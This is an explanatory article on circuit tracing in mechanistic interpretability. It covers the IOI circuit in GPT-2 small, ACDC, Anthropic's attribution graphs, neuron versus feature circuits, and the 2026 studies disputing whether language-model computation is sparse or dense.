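# Sparse circuits and the explanation of neural network behaviour: what circuit tracing shows when no small circuit exists, and when one does

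## How circuit tracing works and what the dispute is about

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for explaining how a neural network carries out a particular task. A researcher picks the task, represents the network as a set of connected parts, and searches for a small group of parts, called a circuit, that accounts for the network's output. Circuit tracing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, and is mostly applied to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

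The methods exist because nobody writes these networks by hand. Developers design a training process, which sets the millions or billions of numerical weights that determine what the network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares recovering that computation to taking apart an engine or a piece of software. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, then test the hypotheses. The paper defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. People disagree about whether circuits meet a standard of this kind.

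### The test sentence

Much of the argument draws on a small task called indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, does this task. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) the model gives the correct name minus the one it gives the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

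One can solve IOI by listing the names in the sentence, striking out any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. This simplicity is part of the task's appeal, because if the network does something like this, one can hope to see it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with existing literature. In that paper, GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the prompts right, presumably on a stricter score than whether it ranks the correct name above the other.

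### A transformer as a graph

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. These vectors make up the residual stream. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each position separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Each adds a vector to it. If $x_i$ is the stream on entering layer $i$, $h_{i,j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th head and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

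$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i$$

and so, at the end of the network,

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{i,j} h_{i,j} + \sum_i m_i$$

where $x_0$ is the initial encoding of the tokens. A last matrix turns $x_{\text{final}}$ into a score for every possible next token. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

The running sum makes circuit tracing possible. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own and is only the total of what earlier parts have added. Any part can therefore feed any later part directly, even across many layers, and researchers can measure how much of a part's input came from each earlier part. The computational graph has the parts as its nodes and these direct connections as its edges. A circuit is a subset of those nodes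 and edges that is supposed to carry out the task. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. A node can be a whole head, a head at one token position, a single neuron, or something that is not a physical component of the network.

Elhage and colleagues showed that an attention head's work separates into two operations. The first sets the attention pattern, which is how much weight the head gives to each earlier position, by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with "key" vectors at the others. The second determines what the head copies from those positions and what it adds to the stream as a result. A method can explain the copying without explaining the attention pattern.

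### Switching parts off

Researchers test whether part of a network matters by switching it off and seeing how the output changes, a method called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the part's output with zero. This is crude because later parts may depend on the signal's usual average level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. Mean ablation substitutes the part's average output over a set of prompts. Interchange ablation substitutes the part's output on another prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. The argument for interchange ablation is that zeros and averages both push the network into states that no real input would produce.

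Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which requires a careful choice of prompts to average over. They averaged over sentences from the same templates but with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name appears at a certain position, but loses which name it is and the fact that one name occurs twice. The ablation therefore removes the information the task depends on and preserves the grammar.

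They then worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only the signal that passes directly from that head to the output with its value on a sentence with other names, and recorded the drop in logit difference. The drop was largest for a few heads in the last layers, called "name movers", which give most of their attention to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The next round of the experiment found "S-inhibition" heads, which change the name movers' queries so that "John" gets less attention. A further round found heads that detect the repetition, by attending from the second "John" to the first one or to the word after it, and pass on the position of the first. Together, these heads carry out the three steps of the recipe, which nobody had programmed into the network.

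The full circuit has 26 heads and uses 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. That count excludes the MLP blocks, which stay in place throughout. With every other head ablated, the circuit's logit difference is within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it retains 87% of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues call this measure, also known as output match or sufficiency, faithfulness, a term other writers reserve for something stricter.

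When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been doing this job took it over. The team guesses that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages backups to form. Whatever the cause, this complicates the whole method, because an ablation can change which parts do a job as well as measure how much they contribute.

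### Superposition

Attention heads and neurons are convenient nodes, but a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues note in their review. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, so that the features overlap. A feature here is a direction in the network's activity that stands for one thing.

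Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a toy network to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When all the features were active at once, the network gave one neuron each to 30 of them and failed on most of the rest. When features occurred more rarely, it could represent more of them, because overlapping features do little harm as long as few are active together. Full-sized transformers are under similar pressure. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have contributed to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

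If that is right, a circuit of heads or neurons may have the wrong nodes. A head in the IOI circuit could be doing several other things in the same sentence, and a graph of heads would not separate them. The two methods below differ mainly in their choice of nodes. One uses heads and MLP blocks and automates the search for a circuit, while the other first trains a new set of nodes.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

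Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, over many rounds of experiment. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies the graph $G$, a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a matching set of "corrupted" prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$. For IOI, the corrupted prompts are again sentences with unrelated names.

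ACDC starts with $H$, a copy of the whole graph, and moves from the output back towards the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges in turn. To test an edge from part $w$ to part $v$, it cuts the edge, which means that $v$ receives the value that $w$ had on the corrupted prompt while everything else in $H$ stays as it is. Then it compares the predictions of the cut-down graph with those of the full network, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are that equals zero when they agree. The edge goes for good if

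$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise it stays. Once the algorithm has been through every node, what is left of $H$ is the circuit.

On the IOI sentence, cutting the edge from a name mover to the output makes "Mary" much less likely, so ACDC keeps the edge. Cutting the edge from a head that has no role in the task changes almost nothing, so ACDC removes it. The algorithm then tests the name mover's own inputs, where it should keep the edges from the S-inhibition heads for the same reason, and continues down to the tokens. Wang and colleagues had already identified every head in the IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues display. On another task, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

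The dispute depends on what the threshold $\tau$ does. ACDC applies it to one edge at a time, so small losses add up, and after $n$ removals the total divergence can come close to $n\tau$. If thousands of edges each contribute slightly more than $\tau$ on a task, ACDC keeps them all. Raising $\tau$ shrinks the graph, but the output drifts away from that of the full network. In practice, finding no small circuit means that no value of $\tau$ gives a graph that is both small and accurate.

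Conmy and colleagues describe a successful run of ACDC as one that ends with a graph that is far sparser than the original and still performs the task well. They also report that ACDC tends to miss the "negative name movers", heads that push the correct name's score down, unless the threshold is very small. The choice of ablation can also determine whether ACDC finds the right circuit. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuits were known, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

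### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which presents a version of circuit tracing that uses features as nodes. They build an attribution graph, which describes the steps leading to one output token on one prompt, rather than trying to find one circuit for a whole task.

They begin by training a stand-in for the model's MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest model they studied, it has up to 30 million features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both the gap between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output, and the amount of feature activity. The second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. In the largest transcoder for Haiku,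 an average of 235 features were active per token. Others have since trained cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely follows the Anthropic team's method but uses a simpler activation function for the features.

The best stand-in for an 18-layer research model, with a transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, produced the same top token as the original on half of a varied set of test prompts. So for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, measure the transcoder's error at every layer and position, and add the difference back in. This makes the stand-in's output on that prompt exactly equal to the original's. Each correction becomes an error node, which feeds other nodes but has no inputs of its own because the method doesn't explain where the missing activity came from.

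The corrected stand-in matches the original model by construction, so the match is not evidence about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the stand-in to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the separate question of whether the stand-in responds to interventions as the original does.

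The next step is to freeze attention. The method takes the attention patterns from the original run, along with the rescaling factors, and holds them fixed. What remains between one feature and the next is linear, and this allows an exact accounting. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the total strength of all the linear routes from the source's output to the target's input, whether they run straight along the stream or through the copying operation of attention heads. A source with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 gives an edge of 2. Add up all the edges into a feature and the sum is that feature's total input, with nothing left over.

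A graph like this can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along paths of every length. To do this it makes all edge weights positive and scales them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these scaled weights, the combined strength of all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

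By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and producing a graph a person can take in. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and they group related features by hand before interpreting it.

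When this works, the result is easy to follow. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that favour naming a sport in general. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to features related to basketball. Suppressing either group of features in the real model had a large effect on the output and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

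Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain the central step in the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found, in which the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A graph for this prompt should therefore show a strong connection from the token "Mary" to the output "Mary" but little about why the connection runs from "Mary". Ameisen and colleagues report this problem on a similar prompt, in which the model has to repeat "Sally" after the second "Aunt", and they concede that older methods explained such cases better. They have found many prompts where their graphs are "essentially useless" for this reason. On another prompt, a garbled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

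### The dispute

Circuit tracing does not produce a small, readable circuit for some tasks and prompts. An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, concerns what to conclude from these cases. In a 2025 comment, Alex Gibson used ACDC as an example and recalled a discussion in which people reasoned that if tracing gives no sparse circuit on a task, "therefore it fails on this task". Gibson did not consider the missing circuit a failure, and thought it showed that "circuit tracing doesn't explain network behaviour, even when it does return a sparse circuit".

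Gibson could not find the earlier thread, so we have only a second-hand account of the criticised view, without the names of those who held it. The view is not a straw man, because anyone who accepts Conmy and colleagues' description of a successful run, which requires a far sparser graph, is committed to something close to it.

The comment combines two questions, and answering the first doesn't settle the second without further argument. The first is whether the lack of a small circuit counts as a failure of the method. The second is whether a small circuit that matches the network's output explains what the network does. Someone could consistently think that ACDC succeeds when it returns an enormous graph, because an enormous number of edges matter on that task, and also that the 26 heads of the IOI circuit adequately explain IOI. Someone else could just as consistently call the enormous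 graph a failure and also distrust the 26 heads.

Gibson reports the view that a method built to find small circuits has failed if it finds none. Gibson argues instead that a network need not use only a few parts on a given input, and that an explanation involving every head of GPT-2 small could still be a good one, just as people understand operating systems that use thousands of parts for a single task. A reply in the same thread disputes the first claim, arguing that the known ways of fitting more computations into a layer than it has neurons work only if few of those computations are in use at a time.

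Opinions vary more on what a circuit shows when its output matches the network's. Wang and colleagues hold that a match is necessary but not enough, since a network could run two copies of a circuit side by side and either copy alone would match. Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses that must be confirmed by interventions on the original model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, argues that similar methods of masking out parts can get good performance on vision tasks even from a network with random weights, so a small circuit's good performance may come more from the search than from the network. One commenter replied that finding a usable screw in a heap of random metal does not prove that looking at a screw tells you nothing about its purpose. *Not explaining GPT 2 small forward passes with edge level*, another LessWrong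 post, objects that the features in feature circuits look relevant, but the edges between them do not add up to anything one could write out as pseudocode.

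## What counts as a sparse circuit, and how sparse the measured ones are

Whether a task has a small circuit depends partly on how one measures size. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found uses only 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position, but 18% of GPT-2 small's heads. Both figures leave out the MLP blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the network's non-embedding weights. With these blocks included, the circuit uses about 73% of those weights.

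A claim that a circuit is sparse therefore means little unless we know what the researchers counted (nodes, edges or weights) and which units they divided the network into (heads, neurons or features). We also need to know whether the count covers one input, one task or everything the network does, and how closely the circuit's output had to match the full network's. Changing one of these can change the measured sparsity a hundredfold, even when the network and the task stay the same.

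### One input, one task or the whole network

How sparse a circuit is can depend on whether it covers a single input or a whole task. Suppose a network can name the capitals of 200 countries and stores each capital in its own neuron. A question about France uses only one of these neurons, or 0.5% of them, but a circuit for the whole task has to include all 200 because each country uses a different one.

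A network can also have few of its possible connections and still use every part on every input. Suppose a network computes whether a string of 1,000 binary digits has an odd number of ones. It can do this with 999 parts and 1,998 connections arranged in a tree, where each part takes two signals and outputs whether exactly one of them is on. If every part took signals from every digit and every earlier part, there would be about 1.5 million connections, so the network has 0.13% of the connections it could have. But the answer depends on every part on every input, since flipping any digit flips the answer. Researchers who train language models with most of the weights forced to zero are aiming for sparse connections, which don't by themselves guarantee that an input will use few parts.

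Large language models look sparse when researchers count active transcoder features. In the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, an average of 88 features out of 10 million were active on a token, or about nine in a million. The share for Claude 3.5 Haiku was similar. But these numbers describe the transcoder rather than the model itself, and they partly reflect the training penalty on feature activity.

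Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the circuits for individual prompts overlap, using the models' own components as nodes. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

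The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. So different prompts for the same task use mostly the same heads and blocks, but mostly different neurons. Part of the reason is that these models have far more neurons (229,376 to 350,208) than heads and MLP blocks (234 to 1,188). When Li and Subramani repeated the test on one model with learned features as nodes, the results were similar to those for neurons.

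The 10% is a chosen setting, which limits what one can infer from the low figure for neurons. A circuit with 10% of the neurons has at least 23,000 of them. Many probably contribute very little, and their ranking could easily change from one prompt to the next without any change in how the model does the task. On most of the tasks, ablating the few neurons that did recur lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

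Nodes in the same kind of graph can also differ greatly in size. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has 24 times as many weights as an attention head, but each counts as one node. In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models Li and Subramani studied, MLP blocks are about 4% of the nodes but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. A circuit with few nodes can therefore include a large part of the network.

### Choosing the unit

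If neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the superposition account suggests, circuits made of neurons should be large and messy. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that re-express a model's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits of ordinary neurons can be just as small as circuits of SAE features, if one counts the right quantity inside the MLP block and scores it well.

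Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has", even though another noun comes between the subject and the verb. Arora and colleagues used four types of sentence and the model Llama 3.1 8B. For each type they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested it on 40 other pairs. They replaced every node outside the circuit with its average and measured output match as

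$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also tested necessity by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the same ratio close to 0.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 brought both measures close to perfect. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons at each position, so 200 is less than 0.05% of those at even one position.

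Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features, mainly because they treated the outputs of the MLP block as its neurons. In this model, an MLP block first computes 14,336 neuron activations, and a matrix then mixes these into the 4,096 outputs that the block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the activations instead of the outputs, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

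A smaller block with four outputs shows why. Suppose only one neuron matters for a task, its activation is 2, and its outgoing weights are 0.5, −1, 0.25 and 1.5. It then adds 1, −2, 0.5 and 3 to the outputs. Counting activations gives a circuit with one node, while counting outputs gives four nodes, each of which also carries contributions from every other neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron's effect can spread over 4,096 outputs.

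Arora and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, that the activations form a "privileged basis". The network applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately, and this favours individual neurons taking on distinct roles during training. The same doesn't apply to the outputs, because one could rotate their axes and adjust the rest of the network to compensate without changing its behaviour. The scores fit this explanation. A few activations scored far higher than the rest, and the important ones were spread through the layers, whereas the important outputs were concentrated in the last two.

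The method for deciding which neurons matter also changed. ACDC cuts one edge at a time and reruns the model, which would take far too long with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Faster methods use gradients, which here are the rates at which the output changes as each neuron's activation changes. Multiplying a neuron's gradient by the difference in its activation between the original and altered prompts estimates the effect of ablating it. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every neuron.

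The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes between the two activations. A popular remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between them. Arora and colleagues used ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and they cite earlier work that found the results noisy in deep networks. Their own method, RelP (relevance patching), treats the nonlinear parts of the computation as constants, fixed at their values on the actual prompt. These include the attention patterns and the rescaling factors, which attribution graphs also hold fixed. The remaining computation is nearly linear, so one backward pass is enough.

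It is only nearly linear because the MLP blocks in this model multiply pairs of numbers. If a neuron's activation is 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication, so the shares add up to 6. Without this rule, the total would double at every such block.

Holding attention fixed gives a neuron no credit for changing where a head attends. But Arora and colleagues ran the final tests on the original model with nothing held constant, so leaving out these neurons would have lowered the output match. Circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons with integrated gradients, but the difference disappeared with RelP. The advantage of activations over outputs also held in two models from another family, Gemma 2.

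This seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' report that transcoder features did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. But their comparison set weakly active neurons to zero, and Arora and colleagues object that this leaves open how well the same tracing procedure would work with neurons in place of transcoder features. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple task with templated sentences, so the 200-neuron result does not carry over to everything a model does.

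Even on this task, the circuit is small only if one counts nodes. Arora and colleagues also looked for the edges that matter among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, and their best method needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% output match. So one can describe the model's handling of agreement as a circuit of 200 nodes or of 100,000 edges, and the second is much harder to read.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues traced how a version of the same model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The procedure returned 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of the total for the leading answers. The researchers picked out 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

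### How close the output has to be

The size of a circuit also depends on how much of the behaviour it has to account for. For example, Ameisen and colleagues pruned the attribution graph for a single acronym-completion prompt to four different levels.

| Pruning threshold | Completeness score | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

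The threshold is roughly the share of influence on the output that the remaining nodes must account for. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each node comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it from the graph's edge weights, without running the model on the surviving nodes alone, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that 55 nodes reproduce 70% of the model's performance.

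The scores in the table don't determine which graph is the right size. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises the score by 0.12, while going from 137 to 236 raises it by only 0.04. A reader who wants the main idea could reasonably stop at 27 nodes, and one looking for a rare but dangerous influence on the output would want more than 236.

The choice of measure matters as well as the choice of level. On a different prompt, a graph scored 0.80 on completeness but 0.61 on the replacement score, a stricter measure that counts only influence traceable to the words of the prompt. The completeness score also gives partial credit when a chain of features leads back to an error node.

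Measures of output match also have problems. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, including questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The usual score is a ratio like the one for subject-verb agreement, except that the baseline is the model's performance on a corrupted version of the question. Let $L$ be the probability of the right answer minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, $L$ was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 for the model on the corrupted question, and 0.10 for a circuit of 5,000 edges. The ratio was 2.15, which would mean that the circuit recovered 215% of the model's performance.

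The circuit did better than the model on this question, which is a sign that it was doing something else. Wu and Barez therefore replaced the ratio with

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

where $M'$ stands for the model on the corrupted question. This score penalises a circuit equally for doing worse or better than the model, and it cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. It gives the marketing circuit a score of 0.

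### Two opposite results on language models in general

All these measures are based on a few chosen answers. A language model's full output is a probability for every possible next token, and a circuit can get the most likely token right while getting most of the other probabilities wrong. In 2026, one research group twice measured how much of a model is needed to reproduce all these probabilities on ordinary text. The group concluded in January that computation in language models is generally dense, but in May it reported pervasive sparsity.

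Both studies used the total variation distance. If $P(v)$ is the probability that the full model gives to token $v$, and $P_T(v)$ is the probability that the smaller circuit gives to it, the distance is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v \left| P(v) - P_T(v) \right|$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 0.7, "John" 0.2 and "her" 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2, meaning that the circuit has put a fifth of the probability in the wrong place. The researchers preferred this to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which ACDC uses, because small errors on very unlikely tokens can dominate the latter.

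The graph was also the same in both. Each token position at each stage of the network is a node. The edges into a node are the separate contributions to it: the vector already in the residual stream, the output of the MLP block, and one vector for each combination of attention head and earlier position. The researchers called the part of the graph they kept a trace. They looked for a separate trace for each input and tested it by setting all other edges to zero.

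In the January study, *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) scored each edge by the L1 norm of the vector it carries, which is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. They worked backwards from the output and kept every connected edge that scored above a threshold. Lowering the threshold made the trace larger. They did this at 15 thresholds on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text.

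On average, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the trace grew, and at no point did adding a small set of edges account for most of the drop. In OLMo 2 7B, traces with 30% of the edges recovered between none and the top 20% of the probability mass. (The top 20% is made up of the most likely tokens, added in order until their probabilities total 20%, and is usually just the first token.) The pattern was the same in all 13 models. Kervadec and colleagues took this as evidence against the assumption of sparsity behind much circuit research.

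Four months later, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) reported a very different curve in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*. A trace could recover the most likely token with 0.1% of the edges, and the top 40 to 60% of the probability mass with 1%. Progress was slow after that, with each equal increase in recovered probability multiplying the number of edges needed by about the same factor.

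| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Texts | about 20 words each | about 40 words each |
| Edge score | size of the vector | size of the vector as a share of everything entering the same node |
| Search | keep every connected edge above a threshold | keep adding the best connected edge until a budget runs out |
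| Trace sizes | set indirectly, by 15 thresholds | 26 fixed sizes, from 0.001% to 80% of edges |
| Result | 30% of edges recovers at most the top 20% of probability (OLMo 2 7B) | 1% of edges recovers the top 40 to 60% |

So the later traces recovered at least twice as much of the distribution with a thirtieth of the edges. Both studies include OLMo 2, Mistral 7B and several Qwen models, so the remaining differences in the models seem unlikely to explain a change this large.

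The change in the edge score probably matters a lot. Suppose three vectors with sizes 90, 5 and 5 enter one node, and the vector of size 90 comes from a second node, which receives vectors with sizes 3, 0.5 and 0.5. With the January method and a threshold of 4, the trace includes all three edges into the first node, two of them minor, but none into the second, so it loses the path back to the input. With the May method, the scores are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 at the first node and 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 at the second. The search takes the 0.9 edge, then the 0.75 edge, and continues backwards along the main path.

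This matters especially in a transformer because vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer, so a fixed threshold favours late layers over early ones. In the May study, most of the edges in the traces that recovered the most likely token came from the first half of the network. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Kervadec and colleagues did not include the raw size from January among the scores they compared in May, and they changed the search at the same time.

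The longer texts also make the percentages smaller. When the number of tokens doubles, the number of MLP edges doubles, but the number of attention edges roughly quadruples, because each head has an edge for every pair of positions. A circuit with the same number of edges per token then makes up about half as large a share of the graph. This could explain a twofold difference in the percentages, but not a thirtyfold one.

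### What 0.1% of the edges amounts to

The May result sounds sparser than it is, for a related reason. In Kervadec and colleagues' example, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer processing 100 tokens has a graph of 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. Over 99% of the edges belong to attention heads, and only about 3,100 are MLP edges, one for nearly every combination of layer and token.

A trace with 0.1% of this graph has about 5,000 edges. In traces of this size from Qwen3-14B, the model whose traces Kervadec and colleagues describe in most detail, about 20% of the edges were MLP edges, 30% were residual edges, and 50% were attention edges. With the same mix, the trace in the example would include about 1,000 MLP edges, a third of all the MLP operations the model performs on the text. A trace with 1% of the edges could include every MLP edge and every residual edge in the model, plus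 some 40,000 attention edges.

Most of the sparsity is therefore in attention. One can remove nearly all of the vectors that heads move between particular pairs of positions and still get the same likeliest token, but one can't remove nearly all of the MLP computation. The share of weights in use could be larger still, because one MLP edge at one token position uses all the weights of its block. A circuit with 5,000 edges for the next word of an ordinary sentence would be hard for a person to read.

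### What the reversal shows

A trace that reproduces the output proves that a trace of that size exists, but a search that needs 30% of the graph doesn't rule out a smaller one. Where two results conflict, the smaller figure is therefore the better estimate of how small a trace can be. In January, Kervadec and colleagues listed among their limitations that a better method might give lower density, and their next paper confirmed this. They had still stated their conclusion about the models more firmly than this limitation allowed. In May, they described their method as giving an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful trace.

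There was already reason to doubt the January method. It adapts an older technique, information flow routes, which also scores edges without testing the effect of removing them. Arora and colleagues report results for that technique on a benchmark that measures how far circuits of many sizes deviate from the full model, so lower scores are better. Information flow routes averaged 0.59 over five tasks on Llama 3.1, RelP averaged 0.08, and choosing edges at random gave 0.74. On IOI, information flow routes scored 0.83, which was worse than random. The January study scored edges differently from the original technique, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but they show how much a circuit's apparent size can depend on the search method.

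Wu and Barez found an even larger effect on MMLU. With a standard gradient-based search on Llama 3.2 1B, they needed 200,000 edges, or 51.7% of the graph, to reach an average score of 0.6 on their measure. They had another model write nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from the edge scores for each of the ten versions, and kept the circuit that best matched the model's answer to the original question. This reached the same score with 5,000 edges, or 1.3%. Choosing the best of ten by output match might favour circuits that match by luck, and such circuits may not explain the model's behaviour. But 1.3% is still a valid measurement of how few edges can produce a matching output.

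Wu and Barez saw a hint of the same problem on IOI. With a budget of 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, a circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while circuits that the same search built for single sentences recovered less than 50% on average. A good search should do at least as well on single sentences, because the task's circuit is one of the options for each sentence. They think the scores from one sentence are noisy, and that averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise.

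Some findings held in both studies by Kervadec and colleagues, despite the change of method. Inputs that needed large traces in one model tended to need them in others, with an average correlation of 0.48 in the January study and 0.52 in the May study. Traces also tended to be larger when the model was less certain of the next token and when that token was a rare word. The correlation with uncertainty was weak, at most 0.28 in January and 0.37 in May. It seems that even a poor search can rank inputs by how much computation they need when its estimate of the amount is far off.

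In the May study, a large part of the computation still looks dense. If only the most likely token matters, 0.1% of the edges are enough, but covering more than 60% of the probability mass takes about ten times as many edges as the 1% trace has. That larger count is also an upper bound, because some of the extra edges may be needed only to undo the damage done by zero ablation, a known drawback of the method that Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge. They have not yet tried mean ablation, which is technically harder in a graph this fine.

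## Whether finding no small circuit is a failure of the method

When a search finds no small circuit, a better search may still find one, as the second of the two studies by Kervadec and colleagues did. The method may also leave out the step that matters or divide the network into unsuitable units. Or the computation may really be spread over many parts. The absence of a small circuit is a fact about the network only in this last case, so one has to work out the cause before drawing conclusions about the network.

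| Cause of the missing circuit | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The graph leaves out the step that matters | Changing that step in the original model changes the answer, but no edge in the graph represents it |
| The units are unsuitable | The same activity, divided differently, gives a small circuit with the same output match |
| The search is too weak | Another search of the same graph finds a smaller circuit with the same output match |
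| The computation is spread out | Stronger searches and other reasonable units keep giving large circuits, and ablating almost any sizeable group of parts changes the output |

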